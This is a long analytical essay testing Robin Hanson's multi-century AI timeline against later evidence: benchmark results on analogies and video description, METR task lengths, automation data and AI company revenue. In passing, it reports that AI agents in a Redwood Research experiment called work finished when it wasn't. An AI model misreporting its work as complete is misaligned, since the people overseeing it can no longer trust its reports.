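Test scores are similarly ambiguous. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which believers in a general method count as evidence for their view. Hanson instead supposes that each task uses many modules, so tasks overlap. The pattern also appears in language models. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80 percent of the differences between models across a range of standard tests. That could mean there is one underlying ability, or that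 bigger models have more of every tool. The distinction makes little difference to a timeline, since abilities improve together in both cases.

Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's history within days, arguing in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still building in knowledge. For example, they had designed the networks that succeeded at labelling images to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. His objection is fair, but designing such a network takes much less work than writing 30 million assertions.

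### Hanson's answer

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that machine learning gives people more reason for hope than older kinds of AI did. If a general learning method can search for the right system, the search may need much more computing than a brain uses, but people might not have to wait very long for that much computing. How long the search takes would then depend on how simple that system is and how close existing methods are to finding it. He thought they weren't close, and that the systems of the day didn't solve many known learning problems.

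He also doubts that learning could recover everything in a brain. In many programs, a hundred lines of code out of 100,000 account for 90 percent of the running time. In a brain, which works in parallel, those hundred lines would fill 90 percent of the volume. Someone could understand nearly all of the tissue and still be missing nearly all of the code, including the parts that handle rare emergencies. Evolution had a very long time to produce those parts. A learning algorithm in a different environment may never encounter the situations that require them.

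A shortage of data may also slow the work. Hanson told Hanania that AI had done best where data is plentiful, as in games, which generate their own, or text, which is abundant on the internet. He blames a lack of data for most firms' poor results with AI. To learn what people haven't recorded, a system has to try things out in the world, which is slow.

I think this last point is his best. It explains why one recipe could work so well for language but much less well for controlling a robot's hands. It also changes the claim from "programming a mind is slow because people must write every tool" to "some tools are slow to learn because the data doesn't exist", and nobody has shown that collecting the data would take centuries.

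His argument about rotting code is weaker. The 2019 post in *Our Future* mentions trained systems in only one sentence, which says that statistical analysis of large datasets generates "a few parts" of artificial code. Otherwise, it compares brains with software that people write. But unlike a programmer, a network in training can't start a new file. It has a fixed number of adjustable values and far more text than it can memorise, so it has to use the same values for many purposes. By Hanson's own reasoning, that pressure should produce something integrated, tangled and hard to take apart, much like the code he admires in brains.

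### How to tell who is right

Hanson has said that experiments on architecture could change his mind. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, vary the amount of work that goes into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. If a better architecture improves performance by 10 percent, he is right, but if it makes a system ten or a hundred times better, somebody could find one and leap ahead. He would also pay attention if neuroscientists found a big structural difference between human and other primate brains, such as one that lets people do more with abstractions.

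Both would be good tests of whether a grand theory of intelligence exists, but they don't help decide between Hanson and Sutton, because neither expects architecture to matter much. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference within a broad range, while its size made a large one. Hanson would expect the first result, but the second casts doubt on his timeline. Similarly, if the human brain is only a larger primate brain, that could reflect a threshold for culture or simply the benefits of size.

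A better test would look at abilities that nobody worked on. Developers would train a larger model by the same recipe, without doing anything special for a chosen list of tasks, and see which ones improve. If people have to build each tool, few of the tasks should improve. GPT-3 partly passed this test for tasks that involve text. Hanson sets a high standard for the harder, physical version. When his interviewers at AI Impacts suggested testing whether a network could do some of the things that bees do, he said that a machine performing the bee dance would be "cute". He would be impressed by an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated simulated world with predators, parasites and everything else that kills insects.

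He also saw that somebody might spend a month on any such challenge and succeed, and that both sides would then argue about whether it counted. The time spent is still worth recording. If the hundredth new task takes as much special work as the first, people are still making tools one at a time, and Hanson's long timeline remains possible. If the work per task keeps shrinking, they have found a shortcut, even if nobody has a theory of why it works.

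## The polled subfields fourteen years later

The researchers in Hanson's poll answered between 2012 and 2017, so the pace of progress in their fields has had roughly a decade to change. At a constant rate, a field that covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years should cover another 3.5 to 7 percent in the next fourteen. The table shows the same calculation for seven of the answers Hanson collected, counting from the year of each answer to 2026.

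| Subfield | Rated by | Share covered in 20 years | Further share by 2026 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 3.5% |
| Knowledge representation | Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 7% |
| Natural language processing | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 13% |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 5% |
| Computer-assisted training | Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Under 0.7% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Under 0.6% |
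| Human-understandable explanation | Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Under 0.3% |

No test measures these shares directly. Test designers usually pick tasks just beyond what current machines can do, and machines tend to master tasks of similar difficulty at about the same time. A score can therefore climb from 5 to 95 percent while the underlying ability improves only modestly. But the predicted changes are so small that a rough comparison with people may be enough to check them. At Mitchell's rate, analogical reasoning in 2026 would be 8.5 percent of the way from its 1992 level to human level, and the best programs should still do far worse than an ordinary person on a fair test.

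### Describing a video

Hanson's poll doesn't cover the video program he admired in 2012, but the program's published scores give a starting point for the field he rated himself. Barbu, Bridge and colleagues (2012), in *Video In Sentences Out*, built it as a chain of special-purpose parts. Detectors for 25 kinds of object, such as people, bicycles and mailboxes, marked where each might be in every frame. A tracker joined the marks into paths, and statistical models of movement picked one of 48 verbs. The last part turned objects into nouns and their speed and direction into words like "slowly" and "leftward". With a vocabulary of 118 words, the program wrote about three sentences for each of 749 clips. Judges found 26.7 percent of the sentences true and 7.9 percent salient (about an important event).

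*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 196 video clips, most of them about ten seconds long. Each model got the same written instructions and wrote a paragraph about each clip, typically of 64 to 95 words. Trained annotators watched the clip and either accepted the paragraph as written or corrected it. On the clips for which all six models had a verdict, the annotators accepted 72.7 percent of the paragraphs by the best model, Qwen3.8-Max, and 54.1 percent of those by the worst.

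The newer standard is stricter because a paragraph fails if it gets one detail wrong or leaves out a central event. That makes acceptance closer to "salient" than to "true". If both 2012 scores had grown in a straight line from zero in 1992 and continued at the same rate, 13.4 percent of sentences would be salient and 45.4 percent true by 2026. The weakest of the six models beats both figures on a harder task. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the footage was different and the older program might have scored higher if it had offered only its best sentence for each clip. Even with those differences, it's hard to see how progress at a rate as slow as Hanson's could produce these results.

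The models do make mistakes that no attentive person would. In one clip of somebody cleaning a tiled wall, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook two hands for two people and described them squeezing and twisting a cloth together. In another, it attributed the camera's motion to some small balls. Each model wrote an overall paragraph and a separate timeline, and annotators caught more errors when they checked the timeline a few seconds at a time. They recorded camera mistakes in 2.7 percent of the descriptions when they read only the paragraph, but in 12.8 percent when they read the timeline. They rejected at least one timeline entry for 35 percent of the paragraphs they accepted.

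About a third of the rejected paragraphs needed changes to fewer than six words. But annotators started from the model's text, which may have made them lenient, and nobody independently annotated the clips a second time. A company, Deccan AI, did the research, which included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

How far this is from human level depends on which people are used for comparison. Khedia and colleagues didn't check human descriptions the same way. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that crowdworkers' descriptions of its videos were generally unreliable, and much shorter than those from a careful procedure with several checks. An ordinary person writing quickly might well fail the annotators' test more often than Qwen3.8-Max did, but a trained describer probably wouldn't.

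### Analogies in letters

Analogical reasoning has the best evidence of any field in the poll, partly because Melanie Mitchell, who rated it, has kept testing it. She had worked with Douglas Hofstadter on computer models that solve letter-string problems, such as what *ijkl* should change to if *abcd* changes to *abce*. Most people answer *ijkm*.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 letter-string problems like this one, along with number puzzles, word pairs and stories. On most kinds of letter-string problem, it scored higher than the average of 57 students. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that the model was repeating its training data, and found that it did worse on altered problems that were less likely to be in that data.

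Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the objection further. They set the same kinds of problem using alphabets with two to twenty letters out of place, or with symbols instead of letters. On the simple problems, people did about as well as before, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Both people and models did poorly on more complicated letter strings. The models also did worse on number puzzles when the blank wasn't in its usual corner, and their answers to questions about stories depended on the order of the options.

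Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people. Its errors also looked fairly human, with 46 percent following a different but valid rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

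Counting can't be the whole explanation, because Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could name the next letter in a made-up alphabet, and they mostly could. The comparison in the reply also changed two things at once. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only an answer, but with code it reasoned in writing first, so either the code or the reasoning could have helped. Which one helped matters to psychologists, but it matters less for Hanson's forecast, which is about how soon machines can do what people do, whether or not they need a scratchpad.

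### Analogies in grids

Much of the later work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell's group uses a simpler variant called ConceptARC, with puzzles each testing one basic idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

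Her group tested three models on 480 such puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 percent when it was given the grids as rows of numbers, and people who saw them as pictures solved 73 percent. o3 solved only 5.6 percent when it was given the pictures, or 29.2 percent when it could also run code. It often misjudged even the size of the grid.

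The group also asked for the rule behind each answer, because a right answer can come from the wrong idea. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that appeared least often, sorted them and took the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it relies on the numbers that encode the colours, which were supposed to be arbitrary. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers used an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct answers.

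Mitchell and her colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can greatly overestimate a model's competence. With tools, o3 solved 75.6 percent of the puzzles in text form, and excluding the 27 percent of those solutions that missed the intended idea leaves about 55 percent. For people, the same correction removes 7 percent of correct answers and leaves 68 percent. About 19 percent of people's correct answers came with a rule that nobody could classify, and excluding those too lowers the human figure to 54 percent. So o3 found the intended idea and applied it correctly at least four fifths as often as people did. The gap is real, but much smaller than one would expect of a field that has come 8.5 percent of the way.

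Newer tests show where models are still weak. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, which no model could have memorised, with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It did best on finding centres (83 percent) and worst on counting (33 percent), comparing (36 percent) and ordering (40 percent). Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

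The last figure is better than it sounds. A model with an independent 63 percent chance of solving each grid would get all ten right about 1 percent of the time. If it instead solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none of them, it would get all ten right 63 percent of the time. A result somewhat below 24 percent suggests that the model has a firm grasp of the rule in some puzzles and a loose grasp in many others. Mondorf and colleagues tested no people and none of the leading companies' closed models, so their results can't be used to measure how far models are from human level.

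*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) used harder analogies, in which the grid represents something in the world. In one puzzle, blocks of "ice" turn to "water" only where they touch "hot water", and the total amount must stay the same. Students solved 58 percent of the puzzles on their first attempt, with small slips counted as errors. GPT 5.2 solved 48 percent, although it had twelve attempts at each puzzle over several versions of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7 percent. Each model ran at its default reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference between their scores, and one person graded all the answers. The four models tested date from late 2025.

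Scores on ARC itself rose quickly. According to Beger and colleagues, the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 percent of a private set of puzzles. A preview of o3 later solved 76 percent of a different set using little computing power and 88 percent using a lot. People averaged 64 percent on a public set that was somewhat easier than the private one. The second version of the test is much harder, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. According to Chen and colleagues, it gives a system no instructions, so the system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, infer the goal and plan a series of actions.

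The score of 88 percent, about five years after the first puzzles came out, seems to reflect machines learning to solve a set of similar tasks at about the same time. It doesn't mean they had covered 88 percent of the distance to human reasoning. But at 5 percent in twenty years, five years of progress would amount to 1.25 percent, which is hard to reconcile with scores above the human average on a test built around basic human ideas of objects, number and space. Someone could defend the constant rate by arguing that puzzles capture almost nothing of human analogy-making, and people do mostly use analogies in conversation, law or science, where nobody scores them. But the critics' evidence, that models use odd rules more often than people do and fail on pictures, doesn't support so strong a claim.

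### Language, knowledge and explanation

At a constant rate of progress, language would be only 33 percent of the way to human level by 2026 according to Cardie's rating, and 15 percent according to Kautz's. Norvig cautioned in 2014 that computers had far to go in answering deeper questions.

Language systems have since improved a great deal. Wiblin says that in December 2025 programmers began getting complete computer games and applications from a single short request, after the model had worked alone for ten or twenty hours. In a Redwood Research experiment, the author spent an hour or two writing guidance for each of two software projects, and AI systems then did what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work on each. The systems had to be reminded of priorities, and their code was poor. Programming isn't the same as understanding language, but a system that can do months of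 relevant work from a page of English instructions has understood most of them. Of all the areas in the poll, language is the clearest case against a constant rate of progress.

Knowledge representation is harder to judge because Hanson asked people to rate their field as researchers conceived it twenty years earlier. In 1992 the field meant finding formal languages in which people could write down what a program should know. Language models largely avoid that problem by learning their knowledge from text, and researchers have to work out afterwards how they store it. Mondorf and colleagues looked inside their models and found that puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, and mostly not by the ideas the designers had used to sort them, such as "inside and outside".

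The 17 percent implied by Shanahan's answer looks much too low if the goal was to give a program a large stock of usable knowledge. But if the goal was a formal language that people write by hand, researchers in the field could truthfully report slow progress even now, and those reports would tell us little about when human-level AI will arrive.

Husfeldt's rating for explanation that people can understand was the lowest of all. Beger and colleagues' work on analogies offers some evidence here, because they asked the models to state their rules in English. In more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, the grid a model produced agreed with the rule it gave. When the puzzles came as pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For o3, the figures were 40 percent and 29 percent.

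That is far more than the 0.3 percent of further progress that a constant rate allows after 2017, if "explanation" means telling a person why an answer is right. But it could also mean showing how the network actually arrived at the answer. A model may give a rule that agrees with its output without having used that rule to produce it, and the experiment can't rule this out. The models' rules were also less natural to read than people's, with more about cells, rows and values and less about shapes and objects.

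### Teaching and grasping

Everything so far concerns text and images on a screen, and it leaves two of the lowest ratings more or less where they were.

For computer-assisted training, the test would be whether students taught by a program for some months end up knowing as much as students with a good human teacher. A model that explains a proof well has one of the skills this takes, but it may still be poor at noticing that a student is bored or has memorised the proof without following it. Hall's "less than 1%" was a judgement about the whole job, so good results on question answering don't refute it.

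Robotic grasping should be judged by success rates in homes and warehouses, on objects the robot hasn't handled before, and by how often a person had to step in. A high success rate on familiar objects in a laboratory would be weak evidence of how well a robot grasps under those conditions. The video results give a small reason for caution. A robot with a moving camera has to distinguish the object's motion from the camera's, and on Khedia and colleagues' clips all six models confused the two about equally often. But those models weren't controlling anything, and robots also use other sensors.

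Dollar's rating, which came with a report of acceleration, would also be consistent with a good deal of progress. If the field had moved ten times as fast since 2014, it would have covered only about 6 percent more of the distance. Robots would still be clumsy, so someone watching one try to fold a shirt might not be able to tell a tenfold acceleration from a constant rate.

### Whether the median subfield is the one to watch

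Hanson expects a broadly capable machine to need most of the subfields. AI Impacts used a simpler rule, that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and named two ways the rule could fail. AI might reach human level in a few subfields so early that people would count the result as human-level AI anyway, or human-level AI might need a subfield that doesn't exist yet.

The median of Hanson's fifteen answers is Mitchell's, which puts human level in 2392. Suppose that analogy, explanation and both entries for language reached human level tomorrow. With the two entries for constraint satisfaction, which was already at human level, six of the fifteen would be there. The eighth answer in order would then be Rossi's 10 percent for constraint reasoning, or one very close to it, and the median would fall in the 2190s. The rule would still put human-level AI more than a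 century and a half away, even if machines could talk, reason by analogy and explain themselves as well as people.

If two more areas then passed the threshold, such as knowledge representation and big data analysis, the median would drop from the 2190s to the present. Because two fields can move the forecast by 170 years, it is not very informative about either date.

The rule works best when fields advance separately, because a median then protects against one lucky or unlucky field. In 2012 they largely did advance separately. The video program couldn't have attempted a letter-string problem, and work on its mailbox detector didn't help anyone studying analogies. Now versions of Gemini appear in the video test, in both Mitchell's and Chen's experiments on grids, and in the explanations. When one model improves, the ratings in several rows of Hanson's table can change together, so ratings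 from fifteen fields are no longer separate pieces of evidence.

Models that progress together can also share weaknesses. Most of the models that Mondorf and colleagues tested did badly at counting, comparing and ordering, whichever company had trained them. A single system also improves unevenly. GPT 5.2 was a better model overall than Gemini 3 Pro, but in the *ARCANA* puzzles about pulleys it never recognised the pulley and solved none, while Gemini 3 Pro recognised it every time and solved 67 percent.

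### An ability that nobody rated

The rule could also fail if the poll missed a subfield. A good candidate is getting a machine to carry a long job through to the end, which none of the people Hanson asked worked on. People with ordinary jobs do this every week, noticing when something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. In 2012 no program could do enough on its own for anyone to ask whether it could finish a long job.

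METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, now measures something close to it. It times skilled people on programming, security and machine learning tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Wiblin, that length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test them.

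Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a colleague, and retries only partly fix this. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes a third of tasks at this length, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Even with unlimited retries and someone to check the work, it would therefore finish only about 67 percent. Reaching 80 percent would require shorter tasks or a better model.

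The gap also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, models succeeded half the time at jobs that take people between a month and several years. It estimated a much shorter length for 90 percent reliability, and expected that to be more like hours or days even at the end of the year. The 50 percent length for these tasks was about twenty times that for METR's tasks. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than METR's. The same model's task length is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the randomly picked ones.

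The reason seems to be feedback. When a model can write tests and run its program against them, it can find its own mistakes and keep going. When it can't, it has to rely on judgement, which the author found poor. The models chose weak ideas, called work finished when it wasn't, and spent their time on small adjustments. He thinks their judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks.

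Suppose a model completes half of month-long jobs and nine in ten day-long jobs. A working month is about twenty days, or a little over four doublings of a day. If both lengths double every four months, the model would complete nine in ten month-long jobs after about a year and a half. Wiblin also points out that METR times people who are new to the code, and that someone who knows it well might need a tenth of the time. Correcting for that adds about three doublings, or roughly a year. If reliability improved at a third of the assumed speed, the two corrections together would take seven or eight years.

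All of these delays are far shorter than a century. But the calculation only covers tasks that a model can already do some of the time. It can't be extended to the third of tasks that the model never completes, because they show no trend. Wiblin counts the difference between clean and messy tasks among the biggest open questions in forecasting. Models might lack one general skill that messy tasks require, which would make Hanson's list of subfields incomplete and favour a later date. Or messy tasks might require many separate kinds of local knowledge, as Hanson has long said human work does.

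### Asking the question again

Nobody seems to have asked the same people again, which would be the simplest way to settle whether the old pace held. Hanson's list ends with Husfeldt in September 2017. In 2020 AI Impacts knew of only two surveys that had asked about fractional progress, Hanson's and its own from 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all of the 2016 questions, so other researchers may have given later answers. One reader commenting on Hanson's post guessed that recent work on language had moved analogical reasoning forward by less than 15 percent. That upper limit is several times what a constant rate would have allowed.

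A repeat of the poll should ask Mitchell, Shanahan, Cardie and the others for the share covered since their last answer, with the field defined as it was then. Someone with twenty years in a field in 2026 started in 2006, and a single figure for the whole period would mix the slow years with the fast ones. An answer near 3.5 percent from Mitchell would mean that the scores had misled nearly everyone. She is one of the most careful critics of those scores, and even an answer of 20 percent from her would mean that her field had moved almost six times as fast as before.

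## Measuring progress by jobs and income

Hanson's second line of evidence is what people pay for, rather than a poll of researchers or a test of machines. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task under conditions its makers chose, and Hanson learned from his mistake in 1983 not to use demonstrations to judge how far away human-level AI is. Paying customers have decided that the machine is worth the money, though they could usually get the work done some other way.

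Hanson points out that human workers earn far more than machines in general, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He writes that the fraction going to AI "has long been very low and has been rising very slowly", and that the time to worry about displacement is when it gets high. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he suggests as a milestone the point at which computers and software together earn as much as human workers. A great many specialised programs could reach that point together, so no single system would have to be generally intelligent.

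Hanson also expects earlier signs. Investors who saw a revolution coming would bid up the prices of companies that make suitable computers or own the software, and people with the right skills would earn more. When he gave the interview, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the newest demonstrations. He thought technology share prices had moved less in the previous ten years than in the dot-com boom of the 1990s.

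### Automation in 832 jobs

Hanson and Keller Scholl, then a graduate student at the Pardee RAND school, looked for signs of an automation revolution in American jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) reasoned that a new kind of automation should change both the level of automation in jobs and which jobs employers automate. They published a much shorter version in *Economics Letters* in 2020.

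Scholl and Hanson took their data from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. One of its questions is "How automated is the job?" According to Singulariki's *Degree of Automation*, an unofficial guide to the database, the answers run from 1 to 5 and average 2.08 across 894 occupations. Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 such ratings, covering 832 jobs between 1999 and 2019, and tested 251 other job features as predictors.

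A job's pay, the number of people doing it and two published measures of vulnerability to automation accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in the ratings. The best 25 O*NET features accounted for about 55 percent, and the other predictors added little. The strongest feature was "Pace Determined By Speed Of Equipment". Repetitive tasks and controlled indoor conditions were also associated with more automation, while creative thinking and physical closeness to other people were associated with less. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the automation came from conveyor belts and ordinary office software.

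If deep learning had begun to transform work, different job features should have started to predict which jobs were automated. Scholl and Hanson found that the best predictors stayed the same over the twenty years, and that the average automation rating did not change significantly. Jobs that became more automated didn't, on average, gain or lose pay or workers. In a note added to his post *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020), Hanson reports that five more years of data changed the results little. The added data end around 2024, before AI systems could work alone for hours.

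The features of the jobs did become more suitable for automation, by enough to predict a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much jobs differ from one another). *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson, 2019) explains this by comparing automation to settlers crossing a continent. Settlers clear land near existing farms and towns, where they can trade. Similarly, when a company automates one task, neighbouring tasks, such as the next one on the production line, get more regular inputs and a more controlled environment, which makes them easier to automate. Automation can therefore spread for decades without much new technology.

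This explanation is attractive, but it weakens the study as evidence about AI. If most of the change between 1999 and 2019 came from older technology spreading after a long delay, the ratings mainly reflect how fast employers rearranged work and are a poor guide to how close the newest software had come to human ability.

The flat average is also less reliable than it looks. In *Automation* (2019), his summary of the study, Hanson concedes that rating standards may have drifted, in which case automation could have increased greatly without raising the average. A bookkeeper whose software did half her work in 2019 might have called her job "slightly automated", just as her predecessor did with a simple spreadsheet in 1999. There were also fewer than two ratings per job on average, so the measured change in a typical job is at best the difference between two answers.

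The finding about pay and employment may hide large effects that cancel out. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their numbers grew by 175 percent. Automation made accounting clerks' work more expert and inventory clerks' work easier to enter, so an average over both groups would show neither effect.

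In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, Aaronson and Phelan (2020) examined what happened to jobs when the minimum wage went up. They concluded that automation had been speeding up since the financial crisis and replacing a broader set of routine low-wage jobs. Scholl and Hanson found no such acceleration, but both results can be right because Hanson allows for effects in narrow categories of work. His result is still decent evidence for his claim that nothing dramatic had happened to American work as a whole by 2019.

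### From a slow trend to a long timeline

A slow trend implies a long wait for full automation only if today's jobs are still far from it. At the observed rate of a third of a standard deviation in twenty years, a shift of one full standard deviation would take sixty years, but the study doesn't establish how many standard deviations remain before full automation.

The O*NET scale allows a guess at how long full automation would take. The average job is 2.92 points below the top. Extending the straight line gives 175 years to reach the top if a standard deviation is one point on the scale, and 350 years if it is half a point. That is close to Hanson's two to four centuries, but the agreement is mostly luck. The calculation assumes that a job rated 5 needs no people, but O*NET rates jobs that people still do. It also extrapolates from the change in the jobs' features. The average rating itself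 did not rise, so extrapolating from it would mean that full automation never arrives.

Hanson has the same difficulty with income. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that a forecast needs a distance as well as a rate, and he uses the question from his poll to get the distance. The income data support his view that change has been slow, but the number of centuries still comes from researchers' judgement.

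### What AI companies earn

Nobody publishes a figure for AI's share of world income, but it can be roughly estimated. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that Americans earn $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, or 46 percent of all US wages. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If workers elsewhere earn the same share of output, workers worldwide earn about $64 trillion a year.

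Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited, come from unnamed sources and project recent sales over a full year. They total $135 billion, or 0.2 percent of what workers earn. In December 2025 the two companies and xAI had a combined run rate of about $30.5 billion, or 0.05 percent.

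So the share is still tiny, as Hanson says, but it's no longer rising slowly. It more than quadrupled in about nine months. (The sum leaves out Google and many smaller sellers, so the true share is higher.)

The time needed to reach Hanson's milestone depends almost entirely on how fast revenue grows. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, which is much slower than its recent pace, and total wages stayed constant, matching those wages would take nearly nine doublings, or nearly nine years.

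| Growth after the first year | Years to reach $64 trillion |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9 |
| Falls by 30 percent with each doubling | About 50 |
| Falls by half with each doubling | About 470 |

The middle row uses the slowdown that Erdil thinks is most plausible for the AI industry. In the last row, revenue rises by the same number of dollars every year. Only growth close to that gives Hanson's estimate of centuries.

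The growth rates of fast-growing software companies tend to drop by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles, according to data cited in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't followed that pattern so far, and kept growing by more than 100 percent a year after reaching several billion dollars in revenue. They have also grown faster than forecast. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in revenue in 2027. Its reported run rate in July 2026 was nearly twice that.

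Erdil cites the internet as a historical warning against assuming that fast revenue growth will continue. He estimates that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Anyone who had extended the trend in 1999 would have expected those companies to take over the whole world economy within about a decade.

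### Why income could be a late signal

Employers take time to use what machines can already do. Freund and Mann, economists who study how AI affects earnings, write that automation has historically changed the tasks within a job long before it eliminated the job. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) looked at American work more broadly in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*. They compared job attributes in 2005 and 2015 and found that most of the change took place within occupations. The number of jobs or workers could therefore stay steady for years while machines took over much of the work.

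Hanson can accept this, because he wants to know when machines will displace people, and unused capabilities don't displace anyone. But he also claims that programmed AI will take centuries to *reach* human level, and a delay between invention and use makes the technology look less advanced in economic data than it is. If employers typically need twenty years to adapt, income figures for 2026 partly reflect the software of 2006.

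A threshold could keep progress from showing up in jobs and income for longer. An employer who needs someone to do twenty connected tasks may still need that person when a machine can do nineteen of them. The machine brings in little income until it can do the last task, and then it can bring in the whole wage. Hanson answers this by assuming that the thresholds for different jobs are widely spread. That assumption is reasonable if each job depends on its own particular skills, but less so if many jobs require the same missing ability, such as carrying a long project through without supervision.

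Hanson expects a sudden change once machines reach human level. He notes that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so an economy could double every few months if factories could also make the workers. They can't, because people take decades to raise. He thinks that if human-level AI were as cheap to rent as human workers, the world would change more in five years than it had in the previous three hundred. On his account, slow growth before human-level AI is therefore compatible with explosive growth immediately afterwards. His estimate of two to four centuries also assumes that the income share will climb for a long time first.

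Falling prices also make income a poor measure of progress, because income is price multiplied by quantity. Computing has become so cheap that machines do vastly more arithmetic than people ever did, for a small part of what people earn. If AI did all the work that people can do remotely, at a tenth of their wages, it would earn about $2 trillion a year on Erdil's estimate of what that work costs. That is only 3 percent of world labour income, so someone watching for Hanson's milestone might conclude that AI was still far from human level.

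Erdil's figures contain a sign of this effect. He calculated in 2025 that AI brought in about $10,000 a year for as much computing as one Nvidia H100, a top-end chip, provides. This had barely changed since ChatGPT came out, although the systems had become much more capable. Customers were getting better work from the same amount of computing without paying more for it.

He replies that AI labour won't be very cheap at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he puts their advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for recent research agents. The advantage shrinks as machines take on tasks that evolution made people good at. He expects the first systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing as the brains they replace. If so, their work will have to cost something like a human wage, and revenue will be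 a reasonable guide to progress.

### The same kind of evidence, with a different answer

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu formerly worked at Epoch AI and now run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Like Hanson, they distrust impressive demonstrations and are interested in what AI earns, but they disagree with his conclusion.

In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel when they expected AI to be able to do everything people can do remotely. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu somewhat sooner. Erdil brought up Hanson's method himself. He said AI had automated a very small fraction of the economy, so extending that trend would give "centuries", but he and Besiroglu disagreed with this.

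They prefer to count the large abilities that AI has gained. Besiroglu named playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning and programming. Each took about three years and a thousandfold increase in training compute. Several more seemed to be missing, including staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and combining sight and sound with reasoning as people do. He thought developers could increase compute another 1,000 to 10,000 times before its cost took up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would be enough for about one more large ability. The others would have to wait for economic growth or better methods, so gaining them all would take decades.

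The count is rough, since it depends on what qualifies as one ability. It also gives the economic evidence a smaller role than Hanson's argument does. Erdil thinks jobs are harder to automate than they look from outside. Travel agents book flights, for example, but booking is only a small part of their working day.

To estimate a date, he extrapolates revenue rather than labour's share of the economy, though he agrees that labour's share would suggest a century or more. His threshold is $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays for work that people could do remotely. In April 2025, extrapolating the chip maker Nvidia's revenue at a constant percentage growth rate gave seven or eight years. But Nvidia's growth since early 2023 had been linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and extrapolating that trend gave centuries. He considered the linear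 estimate far too pessimistic and settled on a median of about twenty years, with perhaps a 30 percent chance of ten or less.

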